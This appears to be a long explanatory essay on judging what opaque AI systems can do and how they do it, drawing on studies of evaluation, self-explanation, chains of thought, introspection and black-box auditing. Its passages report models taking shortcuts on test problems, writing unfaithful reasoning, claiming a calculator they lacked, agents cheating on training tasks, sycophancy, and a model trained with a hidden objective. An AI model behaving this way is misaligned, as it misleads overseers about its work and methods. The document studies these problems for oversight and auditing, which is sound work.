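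Calling a solution "invalid" can mean two things. The solution may fail to establish its answer, as in the thallium case, or it may establish the answer without using the ability that the test was meant to measure. The search for the primes is open to at most the second objection, which depends on the purpose of the test. The search is fine for someone who needs the factors, but it shows little about whether the system can prove theorems about primes. A better test of that would be a problem that a search can't solve, such as one with six large primes scattered far apart, where the same search would fail.

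Evaluators can also be wrong about which method a task requires. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) concluded that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for some visual reasoning tasks that other researchers had thought required them. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a system uses feedback.

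Ren and colleagues also tested whether the models could have solved the problems properly. They told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest version of the instruction, correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers that the judge did not flag fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost correct answers had therefore come from flagged solutions, and the models rarely replaced these with sound ones, which suggests that they couldn't. On competition mathematics, though, one version of the instruction raised the share of correct, unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had apparently taken shortcuts on some problems they were able to solve properly. Alternatively, the instruction may only have led them to write solutions that look more rigorous, since the judge reads what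 a model writes, which may not match what the model did.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know whether a system has discovered how something in the world works. Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately from the shapes of their orbits. Newton explained those orbits with a law of gravitation that also applied to problems Kepler's rules did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that could make predictions like Kepler's had also learned Newton's law.

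They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly for solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (a value of 1 would mean no error at all). They then trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

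m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already used the law should need few examples to learn this. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They next trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

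The comparison isn't entirely fair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. Positions alone therefore reveal very little about the planet's mass, and even a system that had discovered Newton's law would struggle to calculate the force. Asking for the planet's acceleration would have been better, because that can be calculated without the planet's mass. But missing masses can't explain all of the result. A system that applied Newton's law with a wrong guess at the mass would still make the force weaken with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

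The experiment is good evidence that the network learned to predict orbits without gaining a general grasp of gravity that it could use on other tasks. It is less direct evidence of how the network predicts orbits, because Vafa and colleagues examined what it learned in further training, which changed its parameters. They say only that it behaves as if it had a collection of special-purpose rules.

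Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Networks trained to predict moves usually chose legal ones. After further training to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, a network often got the board wrong but still produced one with the right set of legal moves. Two different positions can allow the same moves, so a network that only has to choose a legal move gains nothing by telling them apart.

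### A faithful account of a reliable model

Biologists, physicists and economists often use explanation tools on reliable models to learn how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a correct description of what such a model does cannot show this without further evidence. We establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

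Some neural networks for detecting Covid-19 relied on differences between two collections of chest x-rays, and tests at new hospitals exposed that shortcut. But suppose a network relied on how patients lay or stood for the x-ray, and sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital. It would make the same predictions as a network that recognised the disease itself, so the two would get the same score on every test with ordinary patients, no matter how many hospitals were added.

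A single patient who has the disease but is positioned like a healthy person could distinguish them. In Oh and Jin's example such patients never occur naturally, so researchers would have to create the case. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the patient's posture, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. Either approach requires knowledge of the disease or the ward that neither the network's record nor its explanation can provide.

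Oh and Jin also argue that two models could agree with nature on every possible input and still work in different ways, and at most one would share the structure of the real process. A scientist who had that one would believe a correct explanation only by luck, since she would have the same evidence if she had the other. Building known causes into a model might force its workings to match nature's, but Oh and Jin answer that scientists would then have supplied that part of the explanation themselves rather than learned it from the model.

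Oh and Jin accept that a faithful account of a reliable model can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test, provided that theory or other evidence makes them worth pursuing. The argument gives no reason to distrust the model's predictions. A hospital that wanted only diagnoses could use the network that relies on posture as long as patients' postures remained correlated with the disease. It would have a problem if a new scanner required everyone to stand the same way.

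### Failures that come from the setting

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In Block's discussion of this distinction, an objector cites Noam Chomsky's claim that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, although boredom, distraction, limited memory and death prevent them from doing so in practice. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers to apply the distinction when they compare people with machines. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of Stephen Hawking, who lost the ability to speak but not the ability to reason. A test that required him to speak would not have measured his understanding of physics.

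Bayes's rule applies here too. A failure is evidence that a system lacks an ability only to the extent that a system with the ability would have been less likely to fail. Suppose the teacher's software cuts off every answer after a few lines, so that a system that can do algebra fails 90% of the time and one that can't fails 95% of the time. Five failures in a row then multiply the odds against ability by only

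(0.95/0.90)^5 ≈ 1.3

Without the cut-off, as in the earlier example, a single failure on an altered equation would multiply the odds against derivation by 14.

The solution-hacking study contains two failures of this sort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no response to 22.7% of the problems because its reasoning was extremely long. If its overall score of 45.7% counts these as wrong answers, it was right on about 59% of the problems it answered. The higher figure may overstate the model's ability, since the problems it left unanswered were probably harder than average. The experts also found that about 3% of the problems they sampled were defective, with wrong reference answers or impossible conditions. A system that solved such a problem correctly could be marked wrong.

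This kind of excuse is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to keep believing in an ability can blame each failure on the test conditions. Block points out that to say what people could do with unlimited memory and attention, we already need a theory of which parts of the mind understand language and which parts only interfere. An evaluator usually has no such theory for an opaque system, but she can often remove the suspected obstacle and repeat the test, much as Pfungst did when he stepped into view while Hans was still wearing the blinders.

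Suppose the archivist's system dates ordinary prints well but gets most panoramas wrong. The website she uses to access it shrinks every upload to the same width, which makes the shop signs in a panorama unreadable. She can cut the panoramas into sections and upload them one at a time. If the dates are now right, the shrinking caused the errors, and she can use the system on panoramas as long as she cuts them up first. If the dates are still wrong, the website's shrinking doesn't explain the errors.

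## Is the system's own explanation evidence of its method?

The archivist would need to do less testing if she could ask the system how it dated a photograph and trust the answer. Language models answer such questions fluently, and in a few cases researchers have been able to compare the answer with what happened inside the model.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In the best-documented case, from 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

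To find out what the model had done, they used a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using units called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. They could then follow which features activated which others between the question and the answer. Two paths ran in parallel:

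1. Some features responded to the approximate sizes of the numbers, one near 36 and the other near 60. These activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. Other features responded to the last digits, 6 and 9. These activated a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table, which in turn activated a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results combined. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

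Nothing in this account corresponds to carrying a 1. But an imitation can work differently from the model it copies, so the researchers also altered the model itself. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced that feature with one for 9 and 9, the model gave the year as 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this is strong evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

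The model's explanation was partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9. But the rest describes the method schools teach, not the one the model used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without that guidance.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes addition in finer detail in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. This model represents a number by its position on several circles, rather as a clock represents the hour. Each circle records the remainder after dividing by 2, 5, 10 or 100, and the model adds on all of them at once. For 36 + 59, the remainders would be

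- dividing by 2: 0 + 1 = 1
- dividing by 5: 1 + 4 = 5, which leaves 0
- dividing by 10: 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves 5
- dividing by 100: 36 + 59 = 95

The largest circle could give the answer alone, but Goodfire thinks the smaller ones help because the largest is too imprecise to distinguish 95 from 94 and 96. The model uses the same method for months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the sum along the circles, the model's answer changed to the matching month. However, they had to use values many times larger than natural ones, and they acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

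The two accounts concern different models, but both models combine a rough size with exact remainders. An explanation can also be faithful without including every detail. If Claude had replied that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, that would have been faithful, even if Claude also represents numbers on circles.

### Stockings and swapped photographs

People also give confident explanations of things they did for other reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers. Chance would produce a split this uneven only once or twice in a hundred such experiments. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether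 it could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general ideas about why anyone would behave that way. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons the participants gave. Such an explanation can be true, but the person giving it has no better basis for it than a bystander.

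In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, a card trick put the rejected photograph in the participant's hand instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they later said they had suspected. When they missed a swap, they often explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as earrings.

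These experiments show that sincerity and detail are poor signs that an explanation is accurate. They don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, because both used situations in which the true cause was trivial or hidden. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast can normally give that as the reason.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it is more likely to be part of the method. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that a chain of thought often leaves out factors that influenced the answer.

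In the simplest test, researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model chooses C only when the hint is there, the hint affected the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a separate 2025 study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, 7%.

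The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the result depends heavily on which hints researchers use and what they count as an admission. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Much newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

An earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues resembled the one with the stockings. They arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 began to favour that position. This lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' written reasoning supported the wrong answers without mentioning position.

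Silence about a hint is therefore only slightly reassuring. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model did or did not use a leaked answer, and that a model which used one would admit it 25% of the time. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the leak, the probability that the model used it is still

(0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 43%

An admission would be much stronger evidence, provided that models rarely claim to have used hints they ignored.

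Barez and colleagues list four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend only on the written reasoning, the reasoning should disclose everything that was causally important, and the reasoning should be sound. They add that the last condition isn't strict, which is sensible because a system that reasons badly and reports that reasoning correctly has still given a faithful report.

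A chain of thought can fail these conditions even when the answer is right. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 might write that the hypotenuse is 16, then add 5, 12 and 13 and correctly answer 30. The 13 must have come from a calculation it didn't write down. Barez and colleagues think such gaps are likely to persist, because a network follows many paths at once, while a written explanation has to present one sequence of steps.

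Some of the researchers' evidence can be interpreted in other ways. They found that a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from a chain of thought. The model therefore did not need the step, but it might have used the step when it was there and another method when it wasn't. An edited chain may also be unlike anything the model would write itself, which would make even a changed answer hard to interpret.

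Tracing a model's internal computation can sometimes show more directly whether its written reasoning is faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the square root of 64, a step it had also written down. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and they found no sign of any calculation. In another cosine problem, they told it that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from the 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, but wrote that the 0.8 had led to the 4.

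Many researchers nonetheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought, and 21.7% had a method or safety argument that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

### When the written steps do the work

Other researchers argue that on hard problems the written steps are part of the calculation. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before producing the next word. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication.

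Suppose a model multiplies 347 by 286 and writes

69,400 + 27,760 + 2,082 = 99,242

An evaluator can change the second number to 28,760 and let the model finish the addition. If the model now answers 100,242, it is using the written number, which would be good evidence for the method. If it still answers 99,242, it either got the total in some other way or corrected the change.

A chain of thought can also help catch misconduct, even if it is not a complete account of the method. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which chains of thought revealed that AI agents were cheating on their training tasks. Some misbehaviour takes planning that a model can't easily do without writing it down, and a monitor needs only part of the plan to appear in the text.

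If a model answers better after writing a chain of thought, that alone does not show that the content of the chain helped. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. In others, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the additional computation, regardless of the text's content. Even a chain that the model needed may be incomplete. For example, a model could write out a long calculation that it needed but never mention the hint that led it to choose that approach.

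Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought may be part of the calculation on difficult tasks, and recommend assessing faithfulness task by task. So 347 × 286 may be a better test of whether a model follows its written steps than 36 + 59, which it can answer without writing any steps.

### Can a model detect a change inside itself?

Planted hints test whether a model reports something in its prompt. To test whether it can report on its own workings, researchers need to know what those workings are, and one way to ensure this is to change them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this ability as mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities for sentences no better than they matched other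 models' probabilities.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted "thoughts" in Claude models. To make one representing capital letters, he recorded the model's internal activity as it processed text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting.

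At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials, they never reported an injected thought, so by the rule of three the false alarm rate was probably below 3%. They reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they can't have inferred it from their own text.

Another of Lindsey's tests resembles the one with the swapped photographs. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model said it was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before that reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, so a researcher could create the intention by changing that state.

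Lindsey requires that a model's report on its own state be accurate, depend on that state, not come from the model reading its own output, and come from an internal representation of the state as the model's own. He doesn't claim to have directly shown the last of these, and he stresses that models still usually fail.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may only be noticing that something is odd. They added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injected thoughts in this condition too. That could be because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But when Singh and colleagues added a third option, that the prompt was the cause, Llama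 did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

They also re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels derived from its own internal activity. In one, the labels described how strongly Llama 3 70B favoured a true answer, such as Paris, over a false one in its prompt, such as Rome. The model predicted 46% of the labels correctly. A simple classifier given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted 50%. As with Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, anyone with the same information could have done as well.

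Other studies tried to measure the ability more precisely or find its mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on Gemma 3 27B. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered single internal components of eight smaller models. Two studies asked models to locate a change, which a model can't do just by tending to answer yes (Zou, Sun and colleagues, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, 2026; Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026).

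| Study | What researchers altered | What the model had to report | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Activity, by adding a concept | Whether it detected a thought | 10.8% detected | 0% false alarms |
| Ferrara | One internal component | Whether its computation had changed | AUC of 0.5007 | 0.5 for guessing |
| Zou and colleagues | Activity at one of ten words | Which word, or none | 44–66% correct, depending on the model | 10% for guessing |
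| Rubin and colleagues | Activity at one of nine sentences | Which sentence | 89.6% or 37.7%, depending on the layer altered | 11.1% for guessing |

Ferrara's models could not report the changes, even though their activity contained the information. A simple classifier reading that activity detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. One of these untrained models gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was noticeably less confident when something had been altered. A model that Ferrara trained specifically for the task got all 200 test cases right. *Training Introspective Behavior* describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned to report planted concepts it had not seen in training.

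A model's training can also suppress correct reports. Training chatbots to refuse some requests seems to teach them to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* disabled refusals in Gemma, using a weaker injection than usual, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied any injection in words while its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting one. Giving it accurate information about how such detection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. A model's denial may therefore reveal more about how developers trained it to talk than about its internal state.

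Zou and colleagues' scores are somewhat inflated because they kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. With one set of labels, Llama also named a word in 87% of the trials in which nothing had changed. But the study shows that the reports depend on internal activity. The researchers found that one group of components affected whether the model named a word at all, and another affected which word it named. They copied the first group's activity from a trial with one altered word and the second group's from a trial with a different altered word. The model then named the second word in 38–40% of trials and the first in only 3–5%.

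Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that noticing an anomaly is introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. Rubin and colleagues doubt that this ability is much evidence of wider self-knowledge. Early in the model's training, when the model was still guessing, a simple classifier could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random parameters. Locating a large artificial disturbance may thus be easy, and success at it doesn't show that a model can report how it solved a problem when nobody has disturbed it.

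### Reporting a rule learned from examples

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether a model could describe how it makes ordinary decisions, which is closer to the archivist's question. They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and less about its price. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between pairs of items as each character would, without ever stating the preferences. They then compared the preference weights that explained the model's choices with the weights it reported in a separate conversation.

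After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Good decisions and good explanations can therefore develop at different times. The preferences were random, so the model couldn't have relied on common sense to give the right reports, and the researchers never trained it to give them. Two smaller models made good choices but gave reports that tended to contradict them, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why.

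They also looked for signs that the correct reports came from the same source as the decisions. They trained 32 models that reported accurately and 32 that didn't, and measured how much each model used the same parameters for deciding and reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. But the two groups overlapped, so an evaluator can't yet use the measure to decide whether to believe a particular model. It is also unclear whether the measure would work for decisions that don't follow a simple formula.

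### What an explanation adds to a record

Suppose the archivist has checked 300 independent dates and found no errors, but the system can't explain any of them. This counts against its reliability only if reliable systems are more likely than unreliable ones to explain themselves well. Say that 80% of systems with a 1% error rate fail to give a good explanation, and 90% of those with a 5% error rate. The missing explanation then multiplies the odds in favour of the worse system by 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1. The 300 correct dates multiply the odds in favour of the better one by

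(0.99/0.95)^300 ≈ 236,000

The first two percentages are invented, but they would have to differ enormously for a missing explanation to outweigh such a record.

A false explanation can be worse than none, because it can mislead people about where to expect errors. Someone who believed Claude carries the 1 might look for forgotten carries. These make a total ten too small and occur only when the last digits add to ten or more. If Claude instead relies on a rough estimate, a bad estimate could make the total ten too small or ten too large, whatever the last digits are. An evaluator could collect the model's wrong answers and check which account fits them better, without looking inside the model.

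If the system's explanation is that it dated a street scene by the women's hats, the archivist can test this by replacing the hats with styles from ten years later and checking whether the date moves later. For comparison, she makes an equally large change to something the explanation doesn't include, such as the shop awnings. Replacing the hats is better than painting them out, because blurred heads might change the date even if the system hadn't used the hats.

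She should also check whether the explanation changes when the method does, for example by pencilling a false year in the corner of some prints. If the system follows the pencilled year but still gives the hats as its reason, its explanations leave out at least one kind of influence. She can then show a different system only the photograph and the date, and ask it to guess what the first system relied on. If its guesses pass the editing test just as often, the first system's explanations are no evidence that it has special access to its own method.

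The hats may still be the right explanation. If the editing test confirms it, the archivist can credit the system with using the hats in that photograph, whether the system, another system or a colleague suggested the idea. The system's own explanations would be more useful if she could rely on them for photographs she hasn't edited. To do that, she needs a record of how often the explanations are right, separate from the record for its dates. If she tests the explanations for 50 randomly chosen photographs and all of them hold up, up to about 6% of the others could still be wrong, by the rule of three.

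## What can an outside auditor establish without opening the system?

The archivist can change the hats in a photograph and upload it again without knowing anything about the system's parameters. Outside auditors often have to work the same way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues noted in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that audits of leading AI systems had until then relied mainly on black-box access.

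Suppose the neighbouring county hires an auditor before it starts using the photograph system. He can only upload pictures and read the dates.

### What queries can show

He would probably begin as the archivist did, by having someone research a random sample, this time from the county's own collection. This supports crediting the system with reliability on that collection and, if nobody has published the dates, gives some support to crediting it with ability.

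The auditor can then change one feature of a picture at a time, as with the shelf-marks and the hats. This can show that credit for ability is undeserved and give some evidence about the method, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if the system goes wrong only when a picture shows both a horse-drawn cart and an unpaved road, an auditor who starts with a picture of a motor car on a paved street and changes one feature of that picture at a time will never see the error. With a list of 25 yes-or-no features, he could test all 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three, but nobody has such a list for photographs.

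The auditor can run some tests without knowing the right answer. A system that adds numbers should give the same total for 36 + 59 and 59 + 36, and if the totals differ, at least one is wrong. Two scans of the same print should also get the same year. If they get different years in 40 of 1,000 pairs, at least 40 of the 2,000 dates, or 2%, are wrong, and the auditor learns this without paying $500 to research any of them. But a system can be consistently wrong. An adder that forgets every carry gives 85 for both 36 + 59 and 59 + 36. Another test exposes this fault. Raising one number by 1 should raise the total by 1, but this adder gives 89 for 30 + 59 and 80 for 31 + 59. Passing a test therefore supports crediting the system with reliability only against the faults that test would have caught.

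The auditor can also search for failures by trying cases he expects to be hard, or by having a program alter pictures until the system misdates one. A single failure refutes the claim that the system never fails, but the number of failures found this way doesn't give a failure rate, because the search was designed to find them. If the search finds none, that supports crediting the system as reliable, even against people who are trying to cause errors, but only to the extent that the search would have found a fault if there were one.

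Finally, he can compare several systems. When two of them disagree about a date, at least one is wrong, so he knows which pictures to research. When they agree, he has more reason to credit the answer, but not much more if they tend to make the same mistakes. He can also test a system's ability well by comparing it with a deliberately limited one. If a simple program given only the borders of the prints scores the same, the first system's score isn't evidence that it can date a street scene from what is in it.

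Credit for a system's method is the hardest kind to support from outside, because two systems can give the same answers to every query the auditor tries and still work differently.

### A carry across five digits

Random testing can easily miss failures that occur only in rare cases. A system that adds most numbers correctly could still make mistakes when a carry has to pass through many columns. In 55,555 + 44,445, for example, the last column adds up to ten and every other column to nine. The 1 carried from the last column turns the next nine into a ten, and the same happens in each column to the left, giving 100,000.

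There are ten billion ways to choose two five-digit numbers, counting those that begin with zeros. The last column adds up to at least ten for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and each of the other columns adds up to exactly nine for 10 of the 100. The longest cascades are therefore

0.45 × 0.1^4 = 0.0045%

of all sums. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, give a lower figure of 0.002%. If a system failed on these sums and no others, the chance that 10,000 random tests would miss the fault is

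(1 − 0.000045)^10,000 ≈ 64%

or about 82% using the lower figure. An auditor who understands carrying could find it with one sum.

An auditor who understands addition can choose sums that produce the longest carry cascades and test them with only black-box access. He could also run more random tests, since about 67,000 random sums of five-digit numbers have a 95% chance of including one of the longest cascades. For ten-digit numbers, he would need almost seven billion.

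Real networks have had milder versions of this fault. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer network that added five-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy but failed when a carry had to pass through three or more digits. A two-layer network they trained on extra examples of the rare cases reached 99.9999%. By disabling parts of this network and examining its internal activity, they worked out how it adds. It sorts the columns by their digit sums: ten or more always produces a carry, eight or less never does, and nine does only if the column to its right produces one. It then combines the results. This finding supports crediting the network's method, and it gives a reason to expect correct answers on all 450,000 of the longest cascades, including those nobody has tried.

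An auditor can list the hard cases in addition because mathematicians understand addition completely, but has no such list for photographs, legal questions or conversation. Theorists have also shown that some rare behaviours can go undetected under any feasible amount of outside testing.

### The case for more access

Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. They want auditors to have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

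They argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave on other inputs without further assumptions. This is correct, but an auditor often needs less than a guarantee. The rule of three gives the county a useful bound, even though it too assumes something, namely that future cases will resemble the sample. The argument is stronger against claims that a system will never do a particular thing.

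White-box access also makes searching for failures much more efficient. An auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an openly available model and also worked on the closed models. An auditor without white-box access can borrow such attacks, but they work only if the two systems share a weakness.

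An auditor who can adjust a system's parameters may find abilities that it doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and several studies found that a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely removed the refusals. An auditor with black-box access sees only the refusal, and can't easily tell whether the model lacks the ability, declines to use it, or never received the request because a separate filter blocked it.

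Another of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can ask the same question as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers, but can test only a limited number of questions. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can identify the user's stated politics from the model's internal activity. If it can't, this is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics. This is reasonable in principle, but a capable model will usually keep track of what a user has said, if only to answer later questions about it. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model uses the information to flatter users.

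The argument for seeing the training data is simpler. An auditor could search the data for leaked test photographs and exclude them, but he could rarely identify them from queries alone.

### Cost, secrecy and immature tools

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. The same tests work whatever is inside the system, and they measure the behaviour that users encounter. Black-box access also carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The article does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

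Developers worry mainly that giving auditors more access might leak their parameters or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely sign confidentiality agreements. But Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

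Cost is a better reason not to examine a system's internals in small cases. Specialists might spend weeks tracing how the photograph system works, and the county would still need to test the system on its own photographs. A fault in a system that millions of people use could justify spending much more.

White-box access is also less valuable if auditors can't interpret what they find. Casper and colleagues accept that the tools for this are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem. Standard tools have produced plausible explanations even of untrained networks, so they could give an auditor false confidence. But an auditor can still use the parameters to search for failures, or retrain the model to see what it can do, without understanding any of its internal activity.

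### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can measure how much auditors miss by planting a fault and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the parameters and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. Four teams is a very small sample, and because the successful teams had both the parameters and the data, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

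Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a larger experiment on much simpler systems. They trained eight models on records from a stroke trial to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependence on others. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. They then made 24 copies, each with one of three kinds of flaw: underestimating the risk for a particular group of patients, reversing the effect of a known risk factor, or adding a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. The first kind of flaw divided the odds of a bad outcome by about 2.7, so a patient with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of 27%.

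The auditor was an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models. It audited each flawed copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses involved the same copy, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A program that Liu and Yang had written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would detect a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

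It also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failures described something that was really in the model but too small to pass, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something they couldn't find at all. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, and in at least 69 of 72 runs on the flawed copies. Learning only that it had reported a problem would therefore multiply the odds that a model had a planted flaw by about

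(69/72) / (21/24) ≈ 1.1

The order of its list was more informative, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. Each report contains a definite claim about the model's predictions, so a person can check it with a few more queries without trusting the auditor.

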